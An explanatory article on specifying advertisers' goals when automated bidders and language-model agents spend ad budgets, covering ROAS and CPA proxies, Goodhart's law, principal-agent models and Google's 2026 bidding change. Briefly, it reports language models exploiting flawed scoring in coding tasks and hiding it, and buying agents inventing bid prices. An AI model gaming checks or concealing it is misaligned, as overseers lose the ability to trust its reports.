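# Specifying what advertisers actually want when AI agents spend their budgets

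## What does an advertiser hand over when software spends the budget?

Companies buy most online advertising through automated auctions. When someone opens a web page, an app or a list of search results with room for an ad, software auctions that space before the page finishes loading. In the early years of search advertising, a person at the company or its agency worked out what a click was worth and typed in a bid. Many advertisers now give software a budget and a target, such as a cost per sale, and let it bid. Since 2025, some have also begun to give written briefs to agents built on large language models, which can choose where the ads run, who sees them and what they say.

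The advertiser is what economists call the principal, the party on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent may be a bidding algorithm, a language model with access to an ad account, or a chain of both. An advertiser may want repeat customers, or growth that pays for itself, but usually gives the software only a number or a few lines of text.

### One ad, from auction to credit

Suppose a shop sells running shoes at $80 a pair, and someone types "running shoes" into a search engine. The search engine gathers ads from advertisers who want to appear for that query and ranks them, typically by combining each bid with its own estimate of how likely the person is to click. The top-ranked ad gets the best place on the page. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays just enough to beat the next advertiser. Search advertisers usually pay only when someone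 clicks, while sellers of banner and video ads often charge each time the ad is shown. Auction decisions have to finish within 100 milliseconds, according to *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026), a guide from the advertising trade site PPC Land.

The person clicks, looks around the shop's website and perhaps buys a pair. Code on the site reports the purchase to the company that sold the ad. The purchase is a conversion, an action the advertiser counts as a success. Another advertiser might count sign-ups or app installs.

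Suppose the shop pays $800 for 400 clicks in one month, and its ads get credit for 20 sales worth $1,600 in total. Cost per acquisition (CPA) is ad spend divided by the number of conversions credited to the ads, here $800 / 20 = $40. Return on ad spend (ROAS) is the sales revenue credited to the ads divided by ad spend, here $1,600 / $800 = 2.

Both definitions contain the word "credited", so someone has to choose an attribution rule, which determines which ad, if any, gets credit for a conversion. Say the shop spent $200 on search ads and $600 on social media ads. Of the 20 buyers, five clicked only a search ad, ten clicked only a social ad, and five clicked a social ad first and a search ad a few days later. Last-click attribution gives all the credit to the last ad or link the buyer clicked before the conversion, so the five buyers who clicked both ads count for search. A first-click rule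 would count them for social.

| Rule | Search ads ($200) | Social ads ($600) |
|---|---|---|
| Last click | 10 sales, CPA $20, ROAS 4.0 | 10 sales, CPA $60, ROAS 1.3 |
| First click | 5 sales, CPA $40, ROAS 2.0 | 15 sales, CPA $40, ROAS 2.0 |

The same people bought the same shoes in both rows, but software that minimizes the cost per credited sale would move money from social to search under the first rule and not under the second. The attribution rule is therefore part of the instruction, even if the advertiser doesn't think of it that way.

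### From a bid to a brief

An advertiser who bids per click works out what a click is worth. If a shop will pay $40 for a sale and one click in 20 leads to a sale, a click is worth $2. The shop enters $2 as its bid, so it hands very little of the decision over to the software.

An automated bidder is software that sets the bid in each auction from a target and a budget. The shop now enters $40 instead of $2. In the simplest version, the software predicts how likely each click is to end in a sale and multiplies that probability by the target. It bids $4 for a click from a searcher with a 10% chance of buying, and 40 cents if the chance is 1%. No person could make that calculation for every auction. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's automated bidding uses more than 20 signals at the moment of the auction, including the device, location, time of day and query. The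 shop gives up the judgment of what each potential customer is worth, along with most of its view of how the software reached that judgment. Platforms can also change how the software treats a target, as Google did on August 17, 2026 for campaigns short of budget, according to *Google Ads Bidding Changes* (Osmundson, 2026).

The older way of buying is disappearing. Rijo notes that Microsoft planned to remove the maximum-price-per-click field from new campaigns with automated strategies starting October 1, 2026, and in August 2026 OpenAI made automated bidding the default for new groups of ads in ChatGPT.

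Other products decide much more than the bid. Digiday's *‘Trust issue is the core’* describes Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ as handling everything from choosing the audience to dividing up the budget. With Meta's suite, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some images and text. Google's software also writes ad copy, and replaces the advertiser's version with its own when it predicts better results. In September 2026 Amazon introduced Full-Funnel Campaigns, which combine search-style ads, display ads, video and streaming television in a single campaign. Shields (2026) reports in *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos* that advertisers choose the products, the creative material and the budget, and Amazon's AI decides the rest. The AI optimizes for outcomes that include customers new to the brand and Amazon's own measure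 of long-term sales, so the company selling the ads can also define what counts as success.

A written brief is the newest form of instruction. The shop might write, "Spend $20,000 by the end of March getting first-time runners to try our shoes, and don't lean on discounts." An agent built on a language model breaks this into steps, which in Rijo's description may include finding out what ad space is available, checking audience segments, negotiating a price, setting up the deal and reporting on what ran.

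The brief contains things that a $40 target can't express, such as the remark about discounts, but it rarely replaces the target. An agent that opens a campaign on a large ad platform usually has to pick a bidding strategy, which means turning the brief back into a number for an automated bidder. An advertiser who writes a brief therefore also hands the agent the choice of target.

### Who owns the agent

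Performance Max, Advantage+ and Amazon's products belong to ad platforms, which sell the ad space and run the auctions for it. This arrangement is convenient, and the platform has data about its users that no outsider can match. But it also lets the seller decide how much ad space the advertiser buys and at what price. "AI is changing control by moving more decision-making into platform algorithms," Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in the firm's *AI Makes Advertising Less Transparent and Harder to Justify* (2026). According to Gartner, a growing number of companies that sell directly to consumers are experiencing sudden swings in results that they struggle to diagnose.

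Agencies, which buy ads on behalf of clients, have started running their own agents. WPP Media has a buying agent, and its competitor dentsu has tested an agent from a demand-side platform (software for buying ad space across many sites) on live campaigns. *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), reviews what executives from both firms said on a panel. The host's recap, published on November 13, says dentsu's pilot improved cost per booking by about 40%, then quotes the dentsu executive as saying that the team could work 40% faster. It does not explain how the two figures relate, name the client, or give the basis of comparison. Brinsa treats the panel as a guide to what agencies are trying but not as much evidence of the value of those efforts, and that seems right.

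Some advertisers use agents themselves. Executives from the clothing company Duluth Trading and the agency Butler/Till described buying ads with AI agents at a Digiday conference in May (Digiday, 2026). *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists confident mistakes, noisy alerts and conversion lag among the difficulties of building one. Conversion lag is the delay between a click and the resulting purchase. An agent that checks yesterday's figures sees all of the cost but only some of the sales, and may cut a campaign that is doing well.

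In-house control is common, at least in search advertising. In a survey by the Medill Spiegel Research Center (2026), 80% of respondents said internal teams lead their use of AI in search marketing, while 36% named agencies and 28% named freelancers (they could name more than one). But leading the work doesn't mean owning all the software. A shop that builds an agent and connects it to its Google account still depends on Google's bidder in every auction, so its wishes pass through two systems, its own and Google's.

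### How a language model operates an ad account

A language model produces text, so it needs a way to call the ad platform's software to upload a headline or pause a campaign. Most ad companies have settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. The platform runs a server that lists the tools a model may use and the inputs each tool takes. The model picks a tool from the list, fills in the inputs and reads the result, so whoever writes the list sets the limits of what the agent can do.

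Those limits vary widely. The ad-buying company Adform published 29 skills that let agents read data but not change anything. X offers 23 tools, ten of which write to live accounts, but every campaign an agent creates there starts paused, according to Rijo. Digiday's *Marketers embrace AI for social and retail media* (2026) reports that Meta and TikTok have also opened their ad systems to outside AI tools. Google's server gained four writing tools on November 2, 2026. They cover labels and assets, the pieces Google assembles into an ad, and are switched on in a standard installation, although the guide still describes the server as read-only. Rijo's *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* (2026) found that none of the four can change a budget.

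MCP connects a model to a tool. Buying an ad also involves a seller, and the industry has two competing standards for that exchange. A group including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025. Its nine tasks cover finding ad space, creating campaigns, managing creative material and optimizing the result. IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical standards body, answered with the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP).

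AAMP arranges a buyer's agents in three tiers. A portfolio manager at the top divides the budget. Specialists in the middle tier handle channels such as connected television or mobile apps, and agents in the bottom tier do the research, buying and reporting. An advertiser's instruction has to stay intact as it passes down through the tiers. Rijo explains that a July 2026 update added a field recording where a price came from, because buying agents could otherwise make up bid prices when they had no real market data.

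In September IAB Tech Lab (2026) announced AAMP 3.0, which covers the steps between an advertiser's brief and its commitment to buy. Its core is a draft specification for how buyers' and sellers' agents exchange proposals, which Rijo (2026) covers in *OpenProposal*. According to PPC Land's *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*, IAB Tech Lab's Shailley Singh listed 13 business functions in August that both AAMP and AdCP cover, rejecting the assumption of many in the industry that the two do different jobs and that a company could adopt both. Agents that bargain with other agents may still be rare. When IAB Tech Lab's public registry of agents reached ten entries in March 2026, all ten were MCP servers.

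### How much the agents may do without approval

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, describes a useful scale of four levels of "action autonomy" in its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions of AI agents. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* (2026) sets out the levels. They predate the current agents and already appeared in a framework from the OECD (2021), alongside the more familiar terms for a human in, on or out of the loop.

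StackAdapt, which sells ad-buying software, asked advertisers about a similar ladder in a survey of 500 marketing professionals at mid-sized and large organizations. The research firm NewtonX ran the survey in May and June 2026, and PPC Land's *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds* (2026) reports the results. The table lists each rung beside the nearest OECD level.

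| OECD level | What the system may do | StackAdapt's wording | Marketers who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Recommends; a human decides | AI recommends, humans decide | 90% |
| Low | Acts only after a human approves | AI prepares actions for approval | 89% |
| Medium | Acts unless a human stops it | AI acts within rules set by humans | 78% |
| High | Acts alone | AI operates autonomously once performance is proven | 50% |

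The third row is a loose match, since a system can stay within its rules while nobody is watching it. The drop on the last row is striking because the question already assumed that the system works. About 34% of people who run campaigns day to day accepted autonomous AI, compared with about 58% of those who set strategy.

These answers show what respondents say they are comfortable with, but companies are more cautious in practice. In the same survey, 77% used AI for reporting but only 40% used it for budgeting and bidding. Digiday surveyed more than 100 marketers in early 2026 and found that, among those using AI in social or retail media campaigns, 32% used it to buy the ads. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, only 8% of marketing chiefs were running campaigns in which several agents operate autonomously. Speaking about how companies manage their ad investment, Hyundai's marketing chief,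 Sean Gilpin, told Digiday, "I don't think anyone's let the agent take the wheel." At the November panel, Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media said that no task should be fully autonomous. Brinsa replied that human approval counts only if the platform refuses to launch a campaign without it.

Rijo concludes that nearly every advertising deployment so far is at one of the OECD's two lowest levels. That may well be true of agents built on language models, but it cannot be true of automated bidders, which place bids all day without anyone approving them. A person can change the target or pause the campaign, but by then the individual bids have already been placed.

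The OECD paper distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, the capacity to form goals and adapt a strategy. It gives the thermostat as an example of autonomy without agency. An automated bidder is much like a thermostat, because it sets bids freely but cannot change the target. Agents built on language models tend to have agency without autonomy, since they can interpret the brief but must ask before they spend.

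Advertisers do not seem to think of automated bidders as AI they have deployed, which would explain why only 40% reported using AI for budgeting and bidding even though platforms are making automated bidding the default. In StackAdapt's survey, just 22% said they had deliberately chosen most of the automation running in their accounts. The other 78% had at least some features running that nobody had explicitly turned on. For 11%, either most of the active features were platform defaults or the respondents could not tell which ones were.

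## What does the advertiser want that the target leaves out?

Most companies advertise because they expect to end up with more money than they would have had without the ads. As a formula, that objective is roughly:

*Value of the ads = margin × incremental sales + value of later purchases − ad spend*

subject to limits on brand damage, legal risk and cash flow. The margin is the share of the price that remains after the retailer has paid for the product and its delivery. An incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without the ad, and incremental sales are the revenue from such conversions. Later purchases count if they come from customers the ads brought in, and again only the margin on them matters. The limits work differently from the other terms. Revenue that arrives in May doesn't help a shop that has to pay its suppliers in March, and most companies would rule out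 a false health claim in an ad rather than put a price on it.

A ROAS target uses only ad spend and revenue. A CPA target uses ad spend and the number of sales, so a $20 pair of socks counts as much as a $200 coat. Neither separates sales the ads caused from those that would have happened anyway, and neither includes later purchases unless the advertiser estimates them and adds them to the figures it reports.

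An advertiser can account for its margin when it sets the target. A retailer that keeps 40 cents of each dollar needs $2.50 in sales to recover $1 of ad spend, so it might set its ROAS target above 2.5. That target becomes outdated when costs change. *Your Google Ads Account Is Hitting Its Targets* (Stemen, 2026) lists outdated margins, repeat buyers, weak leads and limits on profitable reach as reasons that accounts meet their targets while the business fails to grow.

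### The campaign with the better ratio

Suppose a retailer with a 40% margin can spend $10,000 on either of two campaigns.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Ad spend | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Credited sales | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| ROAS | 8 | 3 |
| Incremental share of sales | 10% | 90% |
| Incremental sales | $8,000 | $27,000 |
| Margin on incremental sales | $3,200 | $10,800 |
| Gain or loss | −$6,800 | +$800 |

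An agent that maximizes ROAS picks A. Campaign A might show ads to people who searched for the retailer by name, most of whom were already going to its website. The retailer's reports would show only the first three rows of the table, because finding the incremental share usually takes an experiment.

Without later purchases, the gain equals spend × (margin × incremental share × ROAS − 1). Campaign A would need a ROAS of 25 to break even, while B needs only about 2.8. Later purchases could make up A's loss, but they would have to be large. If the average order is $100, A brings in 80 incremental orders, and each would have to lead to another $85 of margin for A to break even.

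The same formula shows that if two campaigns have the same cost, margin and incremental share, the one with the higher ROAS also makes more money. ROAS can rank them wrongly when their margins or incremental shares differ, as they may well do between an ad for people who already know the shop and one for strangers.

### Average and marginal return

ROAS is also an average, but a budget decision depends on what the next dollar brings in. Suppose every sale in a campaign is incremental, the margin is again 40%, and the campaign wins the easiest customers first.

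| Total spend | Total sales | ROAS | Sales per extra dollar | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $25,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 4.0 | 3.0 | $6,000 |
| $15,000 | $48,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | $4,200 |
| $20,000 | $52,000 | 2.6 | 0.8 | $800 |

The retailer should stop at $10,000, since each extra dollar after that brings in less than the $2.50 in sales it needs to break even. Profit peaks where margin × R′(S) = 1. Here R(S) is the sales from spending S, and R′(S) is the extra sales from one more dollar.

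Software that maximizes ROAS would spend $5,000 or less and give up at least $1,000 of profit. Software that spends as much as it can while keeping ROAS above 2.5 would spend $20,000 and give up $5,200 of profit, yet its reports would show the campaign comfortably meeting its target. A target of 4 happens to produce the right spending level here, but the retailer could choose that target only if it already knew the figures in the table.

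### Why harder optimization widens the gap

CPA and ROAS are proxies, measurable stand-ins for a goal that is harder to measure. A proxy may track the goal well enough until someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control, and Goodhart's law now refers to almost any failure of this kind. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind these failures, which often occur together. They argue that the damage depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, so they consider the law especially important for AI.

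Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Suppose the reported ROAS of each of a shop's 500 keywords is its true value plus some luck. The keywords at the top of the list are likely to be both good and lucky, and an agent that selects more strictly gets more of both. If the average is 3, and the variance of the true values is four times that of the luck, a keyword with a reported ROAS of 8 will on average have a true value of 7 (assuming both follow a bell curve). *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because the agent can use Bayes' rule to pull each estimate back toward the average.

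Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. A company's past campaigns may have cost between $5 and $15 per sign-up, and the cheaper ones may have found customers just as well. A campaign that delivers sign-ups for 10 cents has probably found people who want the free gift. The company could not have predicted this from its past results because none of its campaigns had cost so little per sign-up.

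Campaign A illustrates causal Goodhart. People who already intend to buy search for the retailer's name, click the ad and buy. Clicks and sales are therefore correlated, but paying for more of those clicks doesn't make more people want the product. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who raises test scores by changing them, without students learning anything.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party has goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An advertiser that pays for clicks or sign-ups gives a similar incentive to every website that carries its ads.

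The agent itself can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded this possibility from its experiments on the grounds that its models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy. That no longer holds for language models in general. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth cites evidence from 2025 that they exploit flawed scoring in coding tasks and hide that they are doing so.

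Optimizing a proxy doesn't always hurt the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme differences occur between the measure and the goal (the tail of the gap's distribution).

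Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend this proof in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* by letting the size of the gap depend on the goal. When the goal and the gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the top-scoring options, but the goal keeps rising. They call this benign. They also construct a case in which huge gaps are fairly common and tend to go with low values of the goal. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls toward its minimum as selection on the proxy gets stricter.

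For an advertiser, much of the gap is credit for sales the ads did not cause. A seller that invents conversions can report any number of them while delivering none, which looks more like the harmful case than the benign one. But this is a guess about the shape of the distribution, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common such tails are in real applications.

### Tasks that nobody measures

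Economists found the same problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that firms often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output, because most jobs include several tasks and a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. Critics of paying teachers for their students' test scores argue that teachers will teach what the test covers and neglect curiosity and writing.

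In the model, an agent divides effort among tasks at a personal cost C, and the principal receives a benefit B. The agent's pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to the measured result. With two tasks, of which the principal can measure only the first, the best bonus rate is:

*α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / [1 + r × σ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)]*

B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder for the agent as effort on it rises, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. The agent's aversion to risk is r, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement.

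The denominator reflects an older idea, that bonuses should be weaker when the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk. The numerator accounts for competition between tasks for the agent's attention. When they compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the bonus for the measured task should fall as the unmeasured one becomes more valuable. For example, if B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is one half, the numerator drops from 10 to 6. It can be zero or negative even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

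Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract can be one with no bonus at all, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a renovation contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the contractor can shift attention freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time would move all of the attention to that goal. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work willingly for a fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner asks.

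Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss fast-food chains in which franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They argue that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, which offsets the temptation to chase sales at the expense of that value. By this reasoning, it is risky to reward an ad agency or platform heavily for credited sales alone, because it doesn't own the advertiser's brand.

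Some of this also applies to software. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that designers of contracts and designers of AI both have to translate their goals into rules or rewards that can guide behavior, and that something is lost in the translation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise treats choosing an AI system's reward as similar to the principal–agent problem.

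Unlike a human employee, an automated bidder has no effort to save and no fear of risk. It also does no unmeasured work on its own, so a fixed wage has no obvious counterpart. The remaining constraint is the budget, which takes the place of the employee's attention. A dollar spent on people searching for the shop by name can't also introduce the shop to strangers. An agent built on a language model may be somewhat closer to a salaried employee, since it can act on a remark in the brief that nobody scores.

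Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is for the principal to restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected one. This doesn't require the agent's willingness, and they argue that it is most useful when performance is hard to measure. For instance, a retailer could bar its ROAS-driven campaign from bidding on the retailer's own name, without having to put a value on new customers.

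### Goals with attributes missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent that keeps optimizing indefinitely. In their model, the principal values all L attributes that describe the world, but the agent's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value.

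Their first theorem states that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in its objective and score higher, so the optimization would not have finished.

Their example is a system that recommends content, whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best mix gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the designer gains at first, but the gains level off and then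 turn into losses, whichever two of the four the system maximizes.

Under the first theorem alone, the principal may not end up worse off, since the missing attributes may not matter much. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the principal does end up worse off. The first is compactness. Roughly, for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this, because more of one good eventually stops making up for losses elsewhere. The second condition is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. Given compactness, for any level of utility, however bad, a sufficiently low floor guarantees that full optimization ends below that level, whatever route the agent takes.

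Neth objects to both conditions. The first objection is that the floor may be too high for any harm to occur. Suppose true utility is the sum of two features, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, an agent that maximizes x alone reaches roughly x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the agent has destroyed all of y. If it had started from x = 3 and y = 3, utility would have fallen from 6 to 4.25. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. An advertiser's objective may well have such a limit, because the owners of a limited company can usually lose no more than they have invested.

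Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves the principal worse off than at the start, and this result doesn't require compactness. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible state has some missing attribute above its floor. If only this condition holds, the agent misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present.

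An advertiser can apply Actual Balance as a test by asking whether any ROAS could make up for losing all of its customers' goodwill. A shop that depends on repeat customers would probably answer no, but a company selling off its stock before it closes might answer yes, in which case a crude target does it little harm.

These results describe where optimization ends up, and Neth stresses that they don't show how soon the harm arrives. They also assume an agent that can reach every possible state. An automated bidder only sets bids, so it can damage a brand through where and how often the ads appear, but it can't change what they say. An agent that also writes the copy and offers discounts can push many more of the attributes the target leaves out toward their floors.

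Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the missing attributes constant or regularly revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. In their model, doing both leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires the principal to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and that a principal who could do that would hardly need a proxy. An agent might instead treat the target as evidence about the principal's goal and try to infer the rest of that goal.

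### When a proxy is good enough

Despite the paper's title, Neth concludes that following a proxy can be the better choice. This is the case when the cost of finding the true goal exceeds the "proxy loss", the difference between the best achievable outcome and the outcome of maximizing the proxy.

In the two-campaign example the proxy loss is $7,600, the difference between gaining $800 and losing $6,800. Suppose the retailer could find the incremental shares with a holdout, a randomly chosen group kept from seeing the ads, at a cost of $2,000 including lost sales. The experiment would be well worth it. But a shop that spends $300 a month on ads would need more than six months of saved ad spend to recover that cost, even if its ads did nothing. An advertiser doesn't know its proxy loss in advance, but it can put a rough upper limit on it, because money wasted on ads can't exceed the budget.

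Neth's paper partly responds to Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024). Nguyen, also a philosopher, uses that term for what happens when a person or group with rich or still-forming values adopts a simplified version from outside, and that version comes to dominate their decisions. For example, law schools once pursued different missions, such as serving a poor local community. After a magazine began to rank them, most turned toward whatever raised their rank. Nguyen repeats the core idea in an interview about a new book, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026): "the simplified version takes over".

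Nguyen and Neth agree that something goes wrong in such cases but disagree about what. Nguyen argues that institutions standardize their metrics so they can count and compare, and that people who adopt these metrics unchanged give up the chance to fit their values to their own circumstances. Neth replies that every proxy distorts by definition but may still help people decide, so we need to ask when maximizing it makes things worse.

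Neth's version is easier for an advertiser to use because it amounts to comparing sums of money. But Nguyen describes how people forget what the number stood for, which Neth's model leaves out. A marketing team may still say it wants growth while judging every campaign by ROAS. Nguyen calls this "application capture", and it can happen without a powerful optimizer.

Nguyen doesn't condemn all proxies either. The definition of value capture expressly excludes a metric that someone chooses for a purpose, reviews against their fuller values and drops when it stops helping, and Nguyen accepts that even value capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks. Neth recommends a similar approach, "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better one. This requires much less knowledge than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, since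 the principal only has to know whether things are getting better or worse.

Neth admits that even this can be hard to tell, because effects may be slow and have other causes. A retailer running Campaign A could notice within a month or two that its profits were falling while its ROAS looked excellent. It would take much longer to see that fewer customers were coming back, and by then a price rise or a new competitor might explain the decline equally well.

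## How does a platform's bidder read a target, and whose interests does it serve?

The effect of even a well-chosen target depends on how the platform's software interprets it. Before August 17, 2026, Google campaigns that ran out of budget often did better than their targets. Google's bidder now aims for the target itself. Google's notice to advertisers, *Changes to target based bid strategies*, gives the example of a campaign with a target CPA of $10 and an actual CPA of $5. Unless the advertiser lowers the target, the actual CPA will move toward $10.

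On a fixed budget of $1,000, a CPA of $5 means 200 conversions and a CPA of $10 means 100. The advertiser could get half as many conversions without changing any setting.

The change covers target CPA and target ROAS in search, shopping and travel campaigns, and in Performance Max and Demand Gen, which show ads across several Google services. Campaigns that are not limited by their budgets should behave as before. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* that Google completed the rollout on August 27.

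### Why these campaigns used to beat their targets

*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), describes the problem that an automated bidder solves. With a target CPA, the bidder tries to get as many conversions as possible while keeping their average cost at or below the target and total spending within the budget.

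Number the available auctions j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let vⱼ be the predicted chance that winning auction j leads to a conversion, and pⱼ the price of winning it. Let xⱼ be 1 if the bidder buys that ad space and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget B and a target CPA of C, the problem is:

*Maximize Σ vⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B and Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ C × Σ vⱼxⱼ*

The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each limit and add both to the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

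*L = Σ vⱼxⱼ + λ × (B − Σ pⱼxⱼ) + μ × (C × Σ vⱼxⱼ − Σ pⱼxⱼ)*

Here λ is the number of extra conversions that one more dollar of budget would bring, and μ is the same for one dollar of slack in the CPA limit. Neither can be negative, and a multiplier is zero when its limit has room to spare. Collecting the terms for a single auction gives:

*xⱼ × [(1 + μC) × vⱼ − (λ + μ) × pⱼ]*

Winning auction j is worthwhile only if the bracket is positive, which means that the price must be below:

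*bⱼ = vⱼ × (1 + μC) / (λ + μ)*

In a second-price auction, the bidder can bid bⱼ, because it then wins exactly the auctions that are cheap enough. First-price auctions require a more complicated formula. The bidder doesn't know all the prices in advance, so it estimates the multipliers from past data and keeps correcting them. For example, if it is spending too fast, it raises λ, which lowers every bid.

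If the budget B runs out while the average CPA is still below the target C, the CPA limit is not binding, so μ is zero and the bid becomes vⱼ / λ. The target no longer affects the bid. The bidder buys expected conversions, starting with the cheapest, until it has spent B.

A simple example reproduces Google's numbers. Suppose the auctions offer 20 expected conversions that cost up to $1 each, another 20 that cost between $1 and $2, and so on. A bidder that buys every conversion that costs up to k dollars gets 20 × k conversions at an average cost of k/2 dollars. The target CPA is $10, and each sale earns the shop $10 before ad costs.

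| Budget | Highest cost accepted | Conversions | Average CPA | Profit | Conversions if CPA is always $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | 200 | $5.00 | $1,000 | 100 |
| $2,250 | $15 | 300 | $7.50 | $750 | 225 |
| $4,000 | $20 | 400 | $10.00 | $0 | 400 |

If the budget is above $4,000, the CPA limit stops the bidder from spending more than $4,000. By then it accepts conversions that cost up to $20 each, twice the target, because cheaper ones keep the average down. The simplest kind of automated bidder, which bids the target multiplied by the chance of a sale, would never bid that much.

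The profit column shows why some advertisers had reason to keep a tight budget. In this example, $1,000 is the most profitable amount to spend, since every conversion up to that point costs less than the $10 it earns. A low budget combined with a loose target got the shop this result, even though the bidder doesn't maximize profit. Aggarwal and colleagues call the bidder's objective value maximization and contrast it with utility maximization, which subtracts the cost of the ads. They note that utility maximization requires the advertiser to state what a conversion is worth in money, which can be difficult.

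### A ceiling or a price

The survey defines the target as a ceiling: the average cost per conversion must be "no more than a stated target". *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) instead reserves the ceiling for a separate product, the cost cap. For target CPA, it lets the average vary around the target by a margin such as 10%, then simplifies the problem by requiring the average to equal the target.

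That equality leaves little to optimize once the budget is fixed. If the average cost per conversion must be $10, then $1,000 buys 100 conversions, however many cheaper ones are available. The bidder also has to make up for earlier deviations. If it has spent $300 by noon on 60 conversions at $5 each, it must spend the other $700 on just 40 conversions, at $17.50 each, to finish the day at exactly $10. The equality requires this if taken literally, though Google has not said that its bidder works this way, and a real system would allow some tolerance.

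When the budget is large enough, both definitions usually lead to the same bids, because a bidder designed to maximize conversions will raise its bids until the average cost per conversion reaches the ceiling. The bids differ when the budget runs out before that point. An advertiser with a generous budget could therefore use target CPA for years without finding out which definition applied.

According to Google's notice, the advertiser can keep the $10 target, lower it to $5 to preserve recent results, or pick a number in between, such as $7. In the example above, a $5 target restores the old outcome. The bidder stops buying at a cost of $10, spends $1,000 and gets 200 conversions.

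The two settings are not equivalent if the market changes, though. If all prices doubled, a bidder with a $1,000 budget and a $10 ceiling would still spend the whole budget, buying about 141 conversions at roughly $7 each. With a $5 target, it would buy only 100 conversions and leave $500 unspent, so the advertiser would have to notice the change and raise the target.

The advertiser can also drop the target and switch to Maximize conversions, which spends the full budget. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* suggests this for advertisers who cannot change their budget but accept that their returns will fluctuate. This strategy has no ceiling on average cost, so it would keep spending even if that cost rose above $10. Frederick Vallaeys, a co-founder of Optmyzr, which sells software for managing Google campaigns, describes the lost combination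 of a tight budget and a loose target as a useful form of "dual control". In *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, he recommends that businesses that need both limits use their own software to monitor results and adjust the target from outside.

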